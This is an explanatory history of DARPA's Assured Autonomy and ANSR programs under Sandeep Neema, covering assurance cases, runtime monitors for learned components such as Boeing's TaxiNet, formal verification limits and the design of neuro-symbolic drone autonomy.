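# DARPA's Assured Autonomy and ANSR programs and the work of Sandeep Neema

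## 2016–2017: Sandeep Neema and the plan for assuring machines that learn

Sandeep Neema is a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University. He works on cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software senses and acts on the physical world, such as cars, drones and ships. From July 2016 to September 2022 he was a program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. Two of the programs he conceived there address how people could have good grounds for trusting a machine that gets part of its behavior from machine learning. DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017 to gather evidence that such machines are safe and keep that evidence current while they run. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) followed in 2022 and aimed to produce AI that would be easier to assure in the first place.

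Neema worked on DARPA programs as a researcher before he ran any. He studied electrical engineering in New Delhi and at Utah State University and earned his doctorate at Vanderbilt, where he became a senior research scientist at the Institute for Software Integrated Systems. DARPA's 2016 staff page, *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, lists three earlier DARPA programs he had worked on, including Adaptive Vehicle Make and Model-based Integration of Embedded Systems. A later DARPA biography, also titled *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, credits him with a third program of his own, Symbiotic Design of Cyber Physical Systems, and says he became a professor at Vanderbilt in August 2020, while he was still at the agency. He now directs the institute, according to Vanderbilt University's *Sandeep Neema*.

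*Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) describes the program manager's job from the experience of its author, the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher. The manager thinks up a program, has thirty minutes to pitch it to the agency's leaders, and spends another thirty answering questions. Many managers prepare the pitch around a standard set of questions, including how people do the thing today and what the midterm and final "exams" will be. If the leaders approve, the manager writes the solicitation and picks the "performers", DARPA's word for the companies, universities and laboratories it funds. The manager then tracks their work and drops approaches that no longer look worth pursuing. Fisher gives six years as the maximum term, and Neema's dates come to slightly more. The goals of Assured Autonomy were therefore largely his, while the tools and experiments were the work of the teams he picked. He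 did not run the program to its end. By May 2022, William Martin was named as project lead in *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a document from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

### What assurance is, and why learning upsets it

Assurance is confidence, justified by stated evidence, that a system is safe and does what it should. Engineers often set it out as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. For example, the claim that a car will not hit a stopped vehicle might break down into three smaller claims: the sensor measures the gap to within half a meter, the controller brakes early enough despite any error within that range, and the brakes deliver the force the controller commands. Test results, simulations or proofs then support each smaller claim.

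Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. People long thought it suitable only for toy problems. Fisher ran the DARPA program that did most to change that view, and in 2017 its researchers let professional hackers attack a Boeing helicopter in flight. The hackers knew the system well and already controlled one partition of its mission computer, but they could not break out of it to disrupt the flight. However, programmers had written the helicopter's software as explicit rules. Neema (2017) wrote in *Assured Autonomy*, his August 2017 slides for prospective performers, that the best existing methods applied only to systems that do not learn and that operate in well-understood environments.

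Neema used the term learning-enabled component, or LEC, for a part whose behavior comes from machine learning rather than explicitly written rules. In DARPA (2017), the program's announcement, he argued that safety standards had been developed for systems that have a human in the loop and stop changing once deployed. A machine that keeps learning in service may come to differ from the one engineers certified.

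A learned component can also fail without changing. A network frozen at release can go wrong the first time the weather differs from the weather in its training data. Neema's program covered both cases. DARPA's web page for the program, *Assured Autonomy*, defines its goal as "continual assurance", which engineers provide provisionally at design time and then monitor, update and evaluate as the system and its surroundings change.

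### Driving to safety

According to Neema's slides, showing that self-driving cars are safe through road testing alone would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion. He cited 2016 calculations by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that if self-driving cars were 20% safer than that, they would need to drive about 11.3 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. This would take 518 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour. If the cars were only 5% safer, they would need to drive 215 billion miles. The $6 billion figure is not in their report, and Neema's slide does not show how it was calculated.

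Kalra and Paddock also calculated a much smaller minimum mileage for cars that kill nobody during the test. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, and C is the desired confidence, the number of miles needed is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). With C at 95% and R matching human drivers, n is 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for the same fleet.

Waymo has now driven nearly that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers, and 82% fewer causing any injury. This shows that driving can provide enough evidence about injuries, which are much more common than deaths and so need fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement in the injury rate. But Waymo had to put its cars on public streets to collect the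 miles. The company treats the record as a check after the fact, and uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. A military drone or ship is unlikely to cover anything like that distance before its first mission.

Simulation costs less but, according to the DARPA announcement, gives very little confidence about rare, disastrous events. Neema preferred to start from explicit safety goals and ask what evidence would show that a system meets them.

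### Two sets of brakes

Neema used car brakes to illustrate the problem. In a manual brake-by-wire system, the driver presses a pedal, a sensor turns the pedal's position into an electrical signal, and a controller turns the signal into braking force. The inputs are a few numbers with known ranges. An engineer can write down what the controller should do with them and prove that a model of the controller does it. Neema marked this system as one for which engineers can provide safety assurance.

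In a car that brakes without the driver, a camera films the road, a trained neural network picks out obstacles, and a controller that is still learning how the car responds decides when to brake. Neema marked this as a system that could not be assured.

A few months earlier, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia had analyzed almost the same system in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017). The safety property is easy to state, since it requires only that the car always stay more than 5 meters from the obstacle ahead. But a proof would have to cover every picture the camera might take, and a color image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can have 256^1,800,000 different values, a number with about 4.3 million digits. A deeper problem is that there is no agreed formal definition of a correct answer for a network that recognizes objects. For example, no equation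 defines which pictures contain a car.

So Dreossi and colleagues looked for failures instead. They compared a car whose network is always right with one whose network is always wrong to identify the situations where the network's mistakes could matter, then sampled pictures from those situations. This kind of search can find crashes, but it cannot show that there are none.

Engineers can get conditional evidence for the camera network, meaning evidence that holds only while stated conditions hold. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes an example from a DARPA-funded experiment. The two Vanderbilt researchers trained a network to judge the distance to a stopped car in a driving simulator, keeping the simulator's rain setting, which runs from 0 to 100, between 0 and 20. On test images the network was off by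 0.56 meters on average, which was accurate enough for the simulated car to stop safely from about 100 meters away. When they turned up the rain, the error in one run reached almost 11 meters and the car hit the vehicle ahead. The rain changed only the camera images and did not make the road more slippery. The average error of about half a meter applied only while the rain setting stayed below 20.

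A runtime monitor is software that checks such a condition during operation. Cai and Koutsoukos built one that never measures rain. It scores how strange each new image is by comparison with the training images, and then computes *p*, the share of 2,040 held-back ordinary images that are at least as strange. A single low *p* means little (a speed limit sign was enough to cause one), so the monitor combines several into

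$$M=\int_0^1\prod_i \epsilon\,p_i^{\,\epsilon-1}\,d\epsilon$$

which grows large only when many of the values are small. Above a set threshold it raises an alarm, and the car can hand over to another controller or to a person.

In 200 simulated runs, the monitor detected all 92 cases of heavy rain and gave at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs, depending on its settings. The average delay was about a second or less, and at the speeds tested a car covers about 26 meters in a second. The counts may make the method look better than it is, since Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that gave short delays and describe no separate runs for that search. An alarm also means only that the input is unfamiliar, not necessarily dangerous. When they tested the method on another simulated car, using painted lines that can steer it off course, the monitor caught all 105 attacks, 69 of which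 caused a crash.

### Four technical areas

In his slides, Neema wrote ordinary evidence as E and conditional evidence as E′, with a box labelled "Monitor & Guard" for the step that turns one into the other. He divided the program into four technical areas (TAs) around that step.

TA1, design for assurance, covered the tools that engineers use before a machine goes into service: models of learned components, formal verification, and simulations that provoke unexpected behavior. TA2, assurance monitoring and control, covered runtime monitors and learning methods with safety limits built into the training. TA3, dynamic assurance, covered assurance cases that a computer can re-evaluate while the machine operates. TA4 supplied the integration and experimentation platforms: the vehicles, their simulators, and the problems that the other teams had to solve.

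For the automatic brakes, a TA1 team might prove that the car stops in time if the distance estimate is accurate to within half a meter, and show by testing that the network is that accurate in light rain. Both results go to TA3 as conditional evidence, and the condition about rain goes to TA2, which builds a monitor for it. While the car drives, the monitor sends its readings to the TA3 assurance case. If the rain gets heavier, the case no longer supports the claim that the car will stop in time, and the car or its operator can respond. The TA4 team installs all of this on the vehicle and runs experiments to check whether the assurance was justified.

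TA3 was perhaps the least familiar part of the plan. Assurance cases had mostly been documents for people to read and accept. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), a paper from the program, points out that learning in operation can invalidate a case that everyone has already accepted. After the program ended, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still listed rules for updating a case from evidence gathered in service as a research topic.

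Neema wanted two different platforms, to show that the methods did not depend on one kind of vehicle, and he barred TA4 winners from the other three areas. His example was a robot ship that would first learn to recognize other vessels and obey the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, then learn to pursue a fleeing ship, and finally learn how both ships handle.

His chart showed the work taking four years, from May 2018 to April 2022. The first 18 months were for initial research and prototype tools, the next 15 for scaling them up, and the last 15 for mature tools and a demonstration on a physical vehicle. Proposals were due on October 19, 2017, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017). The winning teams started work in 2018.

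### The targets

Neema also included a table of measures for judging the program, which he labelled as an illustration. Proposers were to come up with their own similar measures, so his numbers show how ambitious he was but were not binding.

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify (TA1) | 10+ dimensions, no LECs | 20 dimensions, 1–2 LECs | 40 dimensions, 2–4 LECs | 100 dimensions, 4–6 LECs |
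| Monitoring overhead (TA2) | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Conditional evidence in the dynamic assurance case (TA3) | not applicable | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
| Physical trials needed (TA4) | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 of that | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A dimension here is one quantity that a proof must track, such as speed or heading. The last entry in that row looks the most ambitious in hindsight. Eight years later, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) still said that neural network verification was workable only for networks of modest size and that realistic sensors were hard to model.

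Overhead is the share of the vehicle's normal computing resources that the monitors use. Cai and Koutsoukos built two monitors. The faster one took about 2.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.9 for the network it monitored. The most demanding version of the other took 75 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images.

The target for physical trials is a thousandth of 10,000 to 100,000, or 10 to 100. The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for miles also works for trials. A hundred trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the machine fails less than about 3% of the time, and ten show only that it fails less than about 26% of the time. Nobody would accept brakes that might fail that often, so nearly all of the confidence would have to come from the proofs, the simulations and the monitors.

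## 2018–2022: what the Assured Autonomy teams built and tested

The teams worked on three vehicles, though Neema had asked for two. Boeing supplied an aircraft and worked with the University of California, Berkeley, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace and the engineering contractor SGT. The US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center supplied a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, and worked with HRL Laboratories, a research company in California. Northrop Grumman worked on an undersea robot with the University of Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt, Neema's own university. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the demonstrations that ended the first phase. More is publicly documented about the aircraft than about the other two vehicles.

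### A camera that follows a line

Boeing's experimental system TaxiNet is meant to keep an aircraft near the painted line down the middle of the runway as it taxis itself. A neural network uses each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in meters (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line (the heading error).

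A hand-written controller then calculates the steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the rule for a Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 meters per second as φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the cross-track error, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle. An aircraft 2 meters off the line but parallel to it steers back toward the line by about 1.5 degrees.

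A person can check that rule by hand, but not the network, which has more than two million adjustable parameters in the version that *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* describes. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the line.

### Searching for failures

Berkeley contributed VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulated conditions for failures. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used it to find and explain TaxiNet's faults and to retrain the network. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which pictures it had used for training, so they could not guess where the gaps were. They later trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments, and the published numbers come from that copy.

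They began by describing the conditions in Scenic, a programming language for scenes that vary at random. The time could be anywhere from 6 am to 6 pm, with six types of cloud and varying rain. The aircraft could start up to 8 meters from the line and up to 30 degrees askew, anywhere along 2,000 meters of runway. VerifAI picked a set of conditions, the flight simulator X-Plane drew what the camera would see, and TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds.

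Because many runs started well off the line, the researchers loosened the requirement. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 meters of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. VerifAI gives each run a score, which for this requirement amounts to

$$\rho=\max_{0\le t\le 10}\;\min_{t'\ge t}\bigl(1.5-|\mathrm{CTE}(t')|\bigr)$$

where CTE is the true cross-track error. A positive score means that the run met the requirement, and a score of −3 means that it missed by 3 meters. Of more than 4,000 random runs, only 55% met the requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway altogether.

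Plotting the scores against each condition showed that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also failed about 1,450 meters along the runway, where a second runway crosses it and the markings disappear. Scores at the crossing fell to about −30.

The erratic results on clear afternoons were harder to explain, since the pictures were bright and TaxiNet did better under cloud. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it as the day goes on. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results went away. They also reran the failed cases with the true position in place of the network's estimates, and every run passed, so the failures all came from the network rather than the controller.

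They then trained new networks on the same number of pictures as before, drawn from the Scenic description.

| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures of the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

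This is a large improvement, and a real aircraft would meet the cause of the afternoon failures on any sunny day. But the tests used the same simulator and much the same mix of conditions as the new training pictures, so the gain might be smaller on a real runway. The last network still strayed several meters at the intersection and did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway.

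In a quicker attempt at a fix, the researchers took the network that scored 82% and trained it further with intersection pictures added, but its score dropped to 73%. This casts doubt on any plan to keep a machine safe by training it on each failure as it turns up. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never meant this prototype for service.

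### Catching bad estimates on the runway

If the network will sometimes be wrong, something else has to detect its errors in time, and Collins worked on this problem. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Cofer (2020) explained in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that a network cannot meet this standard because nothing in its code traces back to a requirement. Cofer's team at Collins left the network unproven and surrounded it with conventional software that engineers could verify.

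Their system also estimates the aircraft's position from GPS, from a conventional program that looks for the line in the camera picture, and from inertial sensors that measure acceleration. One piece of software picks the most trustworthy estimate. Another predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to carry on, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids needless stops on the runway. The team generated both pieces of software from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

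To test the design, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning pictures and tested taxiing at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon pictures and tested at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides show individual runs, so they give no failure rate.

Cofer noted that the approach could have a problem, because the monitors and the backup need to be easier to verify than the network. This seems achievable for following a line, since GPS and inertial sensors can locate the aircraft without camera images, but those sensors cannot detect a truck on the runway.

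Berkeley's "eyes-closed" safety kernel is meant for moving obstacles like the truck. If the camera fails while the aircraft is taxiing near the truck, the aircraft has to allow for every path that the truck's engine and steering make possible. The kernel is the set of relative positions from which the aircraft still has a maneuver that avoids all of those paths, even if the camera never comes back. In *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, Laine, Chiu and Tomlin treated the problem as a game in which the aircraft commits to a plan and the truck then makes the worst possible reply. They calculated the kernel by solving two partial differential equations.

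If both vehicles behave as the model assumes, an aircraft is guaranteed to avoid a collision by always staying inside the kernel and starting the escape maneuver the moment it loses sight of the truck. This requires the aircraft to detect the loss instantly, which *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* describes as very challenging in practice. The mathematics covers only the response to the loss, although DARPA also credited the method with detecting it.

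Boeing and its partners tried their tools in a simulator and on a small test aircraft. In the live exercise the software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When someone degraded or blocked the camera feed, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. The exercise shows that the tools could work together on a real aircraft, but DARPA published no count of trials or failures, so it doesn't show how reliable they were.

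### A number for confidence

SGT's researchers wanted to measure how far the aircraft could be trusted at each moment. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai defined an assurance measure as the probability that a stated property of the system holds, given everything observed so far. For taxiing, this was Pr(|CTE| < 2 m), the probability that the aircraft is really within 2 meters of the line.

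They calculated it with a dynamic Bayesian network, a statistical model that updates its probabilities at every time step. The model combines the current picture, TaxiNet's two estimates, a check for unusual pictures, and the aircraft's likely movement since the last step. It also forecasts about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would take to run off the side after crossing the 2-meter limit.

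In one simulated run the measure was about 95%. The researchers treated the claim of safe taxiing as broken once the model's estimated probability of being outside the limit reached 30%. Boeing's engineers helped choose that threshold, a judgment about acceptable risk that balanced the danger of running off the runway against stopping too often.

The most striking result came from a version of TaxiNet trained in clear weather and tested under an overcast midday sky. Its own estimates revealed only 1% of the moments when the aircraft was more than 2 meters off the line, while the statistical model detected 99%. But the statistical model also raised a false alarm in about 20% of the moments when the aircraft was where it should have been. These were simulations, and the researchers acknowledged that their validation was not exhaustive.

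The measure was supposed to feed a dynamic assurance case. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) used TaxiNet in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* to show how that might look. Their software colors each claim in the argument green, orange or red, depending on whether its conditional evidence still holds. One such condition is that a monitor has received a signal in each of the last three time steps. Under the strict version of the rules, one red claim also turns the claim above it red.

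### On land and under the sea

The Army's vehicle sensed its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. HRL's learned software labelled each point as ground or not ground, and the vehicle treated the non-ground points as possible obstacles. HRL used computer-checked proofs about mathematical models of its learned components, and a monitor that measured how far the vehicle's behavior drifted from the model. HRL also used its tools to identify circumstances in which the software would misbehave, and the researchers confirmed these in simulation before moving to the MRZR.

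According to DARPA, the labelling method satisfied "mathematical correctness properties" and clearly outperformed a baseline as the vehicle drove a planned path around obstacles. DARPA did not give the size of the improvement or specify the properties. The properties matter because, for example, a proof that the software always assigns exactly one label to each point would be worth much less than a proof that it never labels a rock as ground.

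Vanderbilt's main product was the ALC (assurance of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems) toolchain. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues described how engineers use this one toolchain to model a vehicle, gather training data in simulation, train a network and its monitor, run verification tools and build the assurance case. The toolchain records which data and settings produced each network, so an engineer who changes the training data can tell which evidence is out of date.

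Northrop Grumman's robot had to inspect structures on the seafloor without a map. DARPA reported that the learned components "significantly" cut the time and energy the test mission needed and let the robot do in one trip what would usually take several. Vanderbilt proved that one learned component, combined with a model of the robot's motion, would not steer the robot into an obstacle within a single control step, but a mission has many steps.

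The team also verified safety during operation, on a one-tenth-scale model car. A network steered the car from camera images at 1 meter per second while a second program calculated everywhere the car could reach in the next moments. If that region touched an obstacle, a slower and simpler controller took over. With this check, which took about 7 to 20 milliseconds on average, the car avoided obstacles it otherwise hit. The check doesn't require understanding the network, but it does require a good model of the car and the locations of the obstacles.

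### What a proof about pictures would have to say

A formal proof needs a written specification, and nobody has one for pictures of runways or cars. Neema wrote "Data is the specification!" on a slide in ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), from a panel held by a University of Maryland laboratory. The training pictures take the place of a definition, but they don't cover anything that nobody photographed.

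Karsai and colleagues reported a proof that VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, would not change its label under a certain kind of disturbance with a strength of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. That is far less than one step of brightness in an ordinary digital picture. The proof shows only that the label stays the same, so the label could still be wrong. It took about ten minutes on one processor core.

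One way around the missing specification is to replace the camera with a mathematical model. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* used a second neural network to generate runway pictures from the aircraft's position. A proof could then cover the generator and TaxiNet's controller together, but only for pictures the generator can produce. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers shrank the pictures from 200 × 360 pixels in color to 8 × 16 in gray, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). This reduced each picture from 216,000 numbers to 128. Besides the aircraft's position, the generator took two numbers that stood for everything else that can vary between pictures, including light, weather and shadows.

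In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), including a Boeing researcher, considered it infeasible to check the camera and network formally, so they modelled only the controller and the aircraft's motion. They then calculated which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft within 8 meters of the line and 35 degrees of the right heading.

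Engineers can use the result to see what the network has to get right. In the simplest version, the network has nine possible estimates, each combining one of three positions with one of three headings. If the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine are acceptable, because each makes the controller turn left. Boeing used these conditions to help write requirements for its network. This seems to be the best answer so far to the specification problem, since it replaces "recognize a runway" with something engineers can test.

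The same conditions can serve as a runtime monitor that guarantees safety within the model, whatever the network does, but the monitor interrupts operation when the network violates them. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 of Boeing's images to estimate how often TaxiNet would do so. The estimated chance of at least one violation approached 100% as the aircraft taxied further.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* used measured error rates instead, and calculated them separately for bright and dark pictures. TaxiNet got the heading category right 91% of the time in bright pictures and 54% in dark ones. For an aircraft that nearly always starts on the line and pointing straight, the worst-case chance of straying too far over 40 time steps was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling all the pictures gave 31%, which is too high for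 bright light and too low for the dark. The method works for a network of any size, but someone has to identify the conditions that matter and collect pictures of them. If an analyst overlooked shadows, for example, the result would hide the problems they cause.

### Progress, and what became of the tools

In January 2020, Neema pointed to three successes, one on each kind of vehicle, but told DARPA that "important work needs to be done" before anyone could deploy the technology. The second phase was to scale up the tools, cover more hazards and cope better with changes in the environment. Cofer listed harder problems for the aircraft teams, including avoiding other aircraft in flight and deciding whether to abandon a landing.

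No one appears to have publicly scored the program against the targets Neema sketched in 2017, and DARPA's reports omit information an outsider would need to do so, such as how many physical trials each vehicle still required. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, one of whom was at the Army Research Laboratory, gave an outside view in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). They credited the program with advancing formal methods and runtime monitoring, but thought the remaining gaps would stay unclear until researchers worked out how such methods fit into the ordinary process of engineering and buying a military system.

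By May 2022, when William Martin was leading the program, it had a public web portal for its tools. Barve (2021) described the portal as offering design software, examples and video demonstrations to users with an account. The program's undated *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* also mention a planned release through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In June 2026, the listing page of the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal had an entry for Vanderbilt's ALC software and a call for papers for a 2024 conference, surrounded by placeholder Latin text.

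Researchers still use the taxiing problem as a benchmark. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) used it with a new set of simulated images to test a method for blocking unsafe actions. *GUARDIAN* (2026) tested a filter that corrects the steering against a simulated attacker who slightly alters what the aircraft observes, which could push an unprotected aircraft past its safety limits. Both papers reuse Boeing's problem rather than apply the program's tools to a working vehicle.

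## 2022: the design of ANSR and its case for hybrid AI

DARPA invited teams to apply to Neema's second program in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), a solicitation dated June 1, about three months before he left the agency. In it, DARPA credited his first program, Assured Autonomy, with verification tools, monitors for learned components and a framework for assurance cases. But DARPA said high levels of autonomy remained "elusive" and blamed machine learning itself.

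Its first criticism was that although the new tools found defects faster, the only way to fix them was retraining, which might not remove the defect or help in other situations. Berkeley's researchers had this problem with TaxiNet, when their quick fix for the runway intersection made the network worse overall. The second criticism was that a monitor can keep a vehicle safe and still ruin its mission. Repeated stops only delay an aircraft on a taxiway, but a drone that keeps breaking off its search may never finish it.

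DARPA suspected two underlying causes: learned components could not take in background knowledge, and they treated their inputs as unrelated. Consecutive observations are usually closely related. An aircraft can't jump three meters sideways between two camera frames, for example, but TaxiNet estimated its position from each frame separately, so nothing in the network ruled out such a jump. SGT's statistical model did account for the aircraft's likely movement, but only as a check from outside the network.

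### Symbols and networks

The older way to build an autonomous machine relies on symbolic reasoning, in which software works with explicit rules, equations and named things. A drone's program might have three modes, "search", "follow" and "return", and a rule that a low battery always switches it to "return". An engineer can read this program, reuse parts of it, and prove that no sequence of events leaves the drone searching on an empty battery.

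But nobody can write down rules that turn millions of pixels into the word "car". Rules also don't cover situations their author did not foresee, and common sense seems to require endless rules. DARPA's example was Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Cyc had millions of concepts and tens of millions of rules, but DARPA still judged it inadequate for many real tasks.

Neuro-symbolic AI, also called hybrid AI, combines neural networks with symbolic methods. *Neuro-symbolic approaches in artificial intelligence* (Hitzler, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) described it as an old field that stayed a niche until the success of deep learning revived interest. Boeing's taxiing aircraft was already a hybrid in the loosest sense, since a network estimated its position and a hand-written rule steered it. DARPA wanted a more ambitious hybrid, in which the network and the symbolic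 methods correct each other both in training and in use.

### How a hybrid might learn

DARPA drew ordinary training as a climb up a hill. Each point on the hill is one setting of the network's weights, and its height is how well that setting fits the training data. At the top, the network fits the data as well as it can but still doesn't represent what produced the data, so it may fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

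The proposed variant adds a search through "domain primitives", which are building blocks such as equations or small functions that make sense in the subject at hand. Suppose the software has to predict how cars will move through a city. The loop would go like this:

1. Adjust the network's weights so that its predictions fit the recorded movements a little better.
2. Search for a combination of primitives that reproduces the same movements. From "follow the lane", "stop at a red light" and "keep a gap", the search might assemble a short program that accounts for most of them.
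3. Combine the two. The program might predict that a car will stop at the light, and the network how sharply this driver will brake.
4. Measure how well the combination fits the data.
5. Repeat until the program stops changing, which mathematicians call a fixpoint, and the combination fits as well as it can.

In operation, the system would again alternate between the network and the rules until it found an answer consistent with both. If the network detected a car on a roof but the rules allowed cars only on the ground, the system would have to reconsider. It might conclude that the object was a water tank, or find a rooftop parking lot on its map.

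DARPA offered this only as a notional approach and expected teams to bring other designs. The sketch leaves some hard problems open. Ten steps drawn from a set of 20 primitives can be combined in about 10 trillion ways, so the search has to be selective. The approach also can't describe behavior that its primitives don't cover. For example, a driver who flees along the sidewalk fits no combination of the three rules above. DARPA gave no proof that the loop would ever settle.

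Neema returned to the same picture of a hill in a later paper he co-wrote, *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025). It proposes using small networks for the smooth parts of the landscape and symbols only for the sharp features, which ordinary training needs a great deal of data or a very large network to get past. The paper briefly argues for this idea and gives examples of related systems, but does not report a test of the full loop.

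In 2022 DARPA based its confidence in hybrid AI on two earlier results. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), Anderson and colleagues trained a system to learn its policy, or rule for choosing actions, as a small program that people could read and verify. According to DARPA, it performed very well in a familiar environment and did not crash in an unfamiliar one. In *3DP3* (2021), Gothoskar and colleagues used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's mistakes about the positions of objects in a scene. DARPA reported accuracy 30–40% above the baseline in several cases. These results are encouraging, but they address choosing actions and seeing separately. A drone has to do both at once, and errors in seeing affect its actions.

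### What DARPA meant by trustworthy

The solicitation defines a trustworthy system by three requirements. The system must be robust to realistic changes in its surroundings and to deliberate interference. It must have an assurance framework that combines different kinds of evidence about safety and risk. It must also be predictable with respect to "some specification and models of 'fitness'", a phrase that DARPA did not explain further.

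Hybrid AI should help most with the specification problem. The Assured Autonomy teams had no way to write a specification for pictures, but an engineer can write "stay 5 meters away from every building" and prove that a symbolic program obeys it. The proof would still assume that the network detects each building. Symbols therefore reduce the specification problem to whether the network's labels are right, which engineers can test but not prove.

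DARPA again divided the work into four technical areas. TA1 teams would invent the hybrid algorithms. TA2 teams would translate the algorithms into a form that mathematical tools can analyze, and produce the proofs and risk estimates. TA3 would supply the drone, its simulator, the data and the background knowledge. TA4 would be a red team, which would attack the other teams' systems to find weaknesses and try to disprove their assurance claims. In Assured Autonomy, Neema had left much of that checking to the teams that supplied the vehicles, so a separate attacker was an improvement.

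TA2 also had to mark where its proofs stopped. An "assured region" is the part of a system's possible behavior for which the team has shown that a given specification holds. The rest is a "region of no-assurance", where the system may well behave safely but nobody has shown that it will. For that region, the team had to estimate the risk and tell the operator.

For example, a team might prove that a drone stays at least 5 meters from buildings in winds of up to 30 kilometers per hour. If the specification required only 3 meters, the proof might hold in winds of up to 40 kilometers per hour. DARPA wanted methods for making this trade-off so that the assured region would cover as much as possible of the mission's likely conditions. This refines the conditional evidence of the earlier program, because the operator learns how risky it is to continue once the conditions no longer hold. With Assured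 Autonomy's monitors, the usual response was to slow down, stop or hand over control.

### The test mission

ANSR's test was a drone reconnaissance flight over a crowded, fast-changing city. At the time, a soldier typically steered such a drone by remote control, watched its video, and worked out who was an enemy or a bystander. In ANSR the soldier would only mark an area on the map. The drone would then choose its own route and build a "common operating picture", a shared map showing friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles, as well as dangerous and safe routes through the area.

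The drone would also carry an "effects payload" to shorten the time between spotting a target and acting on it. In military usage, "effects" can cover anything from jamming a radio to firing a weapon, and DARPA did not say which it meant. A "human on-the-loop" would control the release. That phrase usually means a supervisor who can step in, whereas a person "in the loop" has to act before the machine can. DARPA also wrote that the human would gate the release, which suggests that the drone would need approval to release the payload, but the solicitation gives no approval procedure. In its public announcement two days later, DARPA (2022) described the mapping mission but not the payload. Neema said in the announcement that assurance would be "integral to trust".

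In the first 18 months of the 48-month plan, the teams would build prototypes and test them in simulations and multiplayer games, in three separate threads. In one, the drone would decide where to fly while the simulator gave it exact data about its surroundings. In another, it would interpret the scene while a person flew it. The third would test only the map, with perfect perception and a human pilot. The next 15 months would combine these threads into complete simulated missions, and the last 15 would end in live exercises with soldiers.

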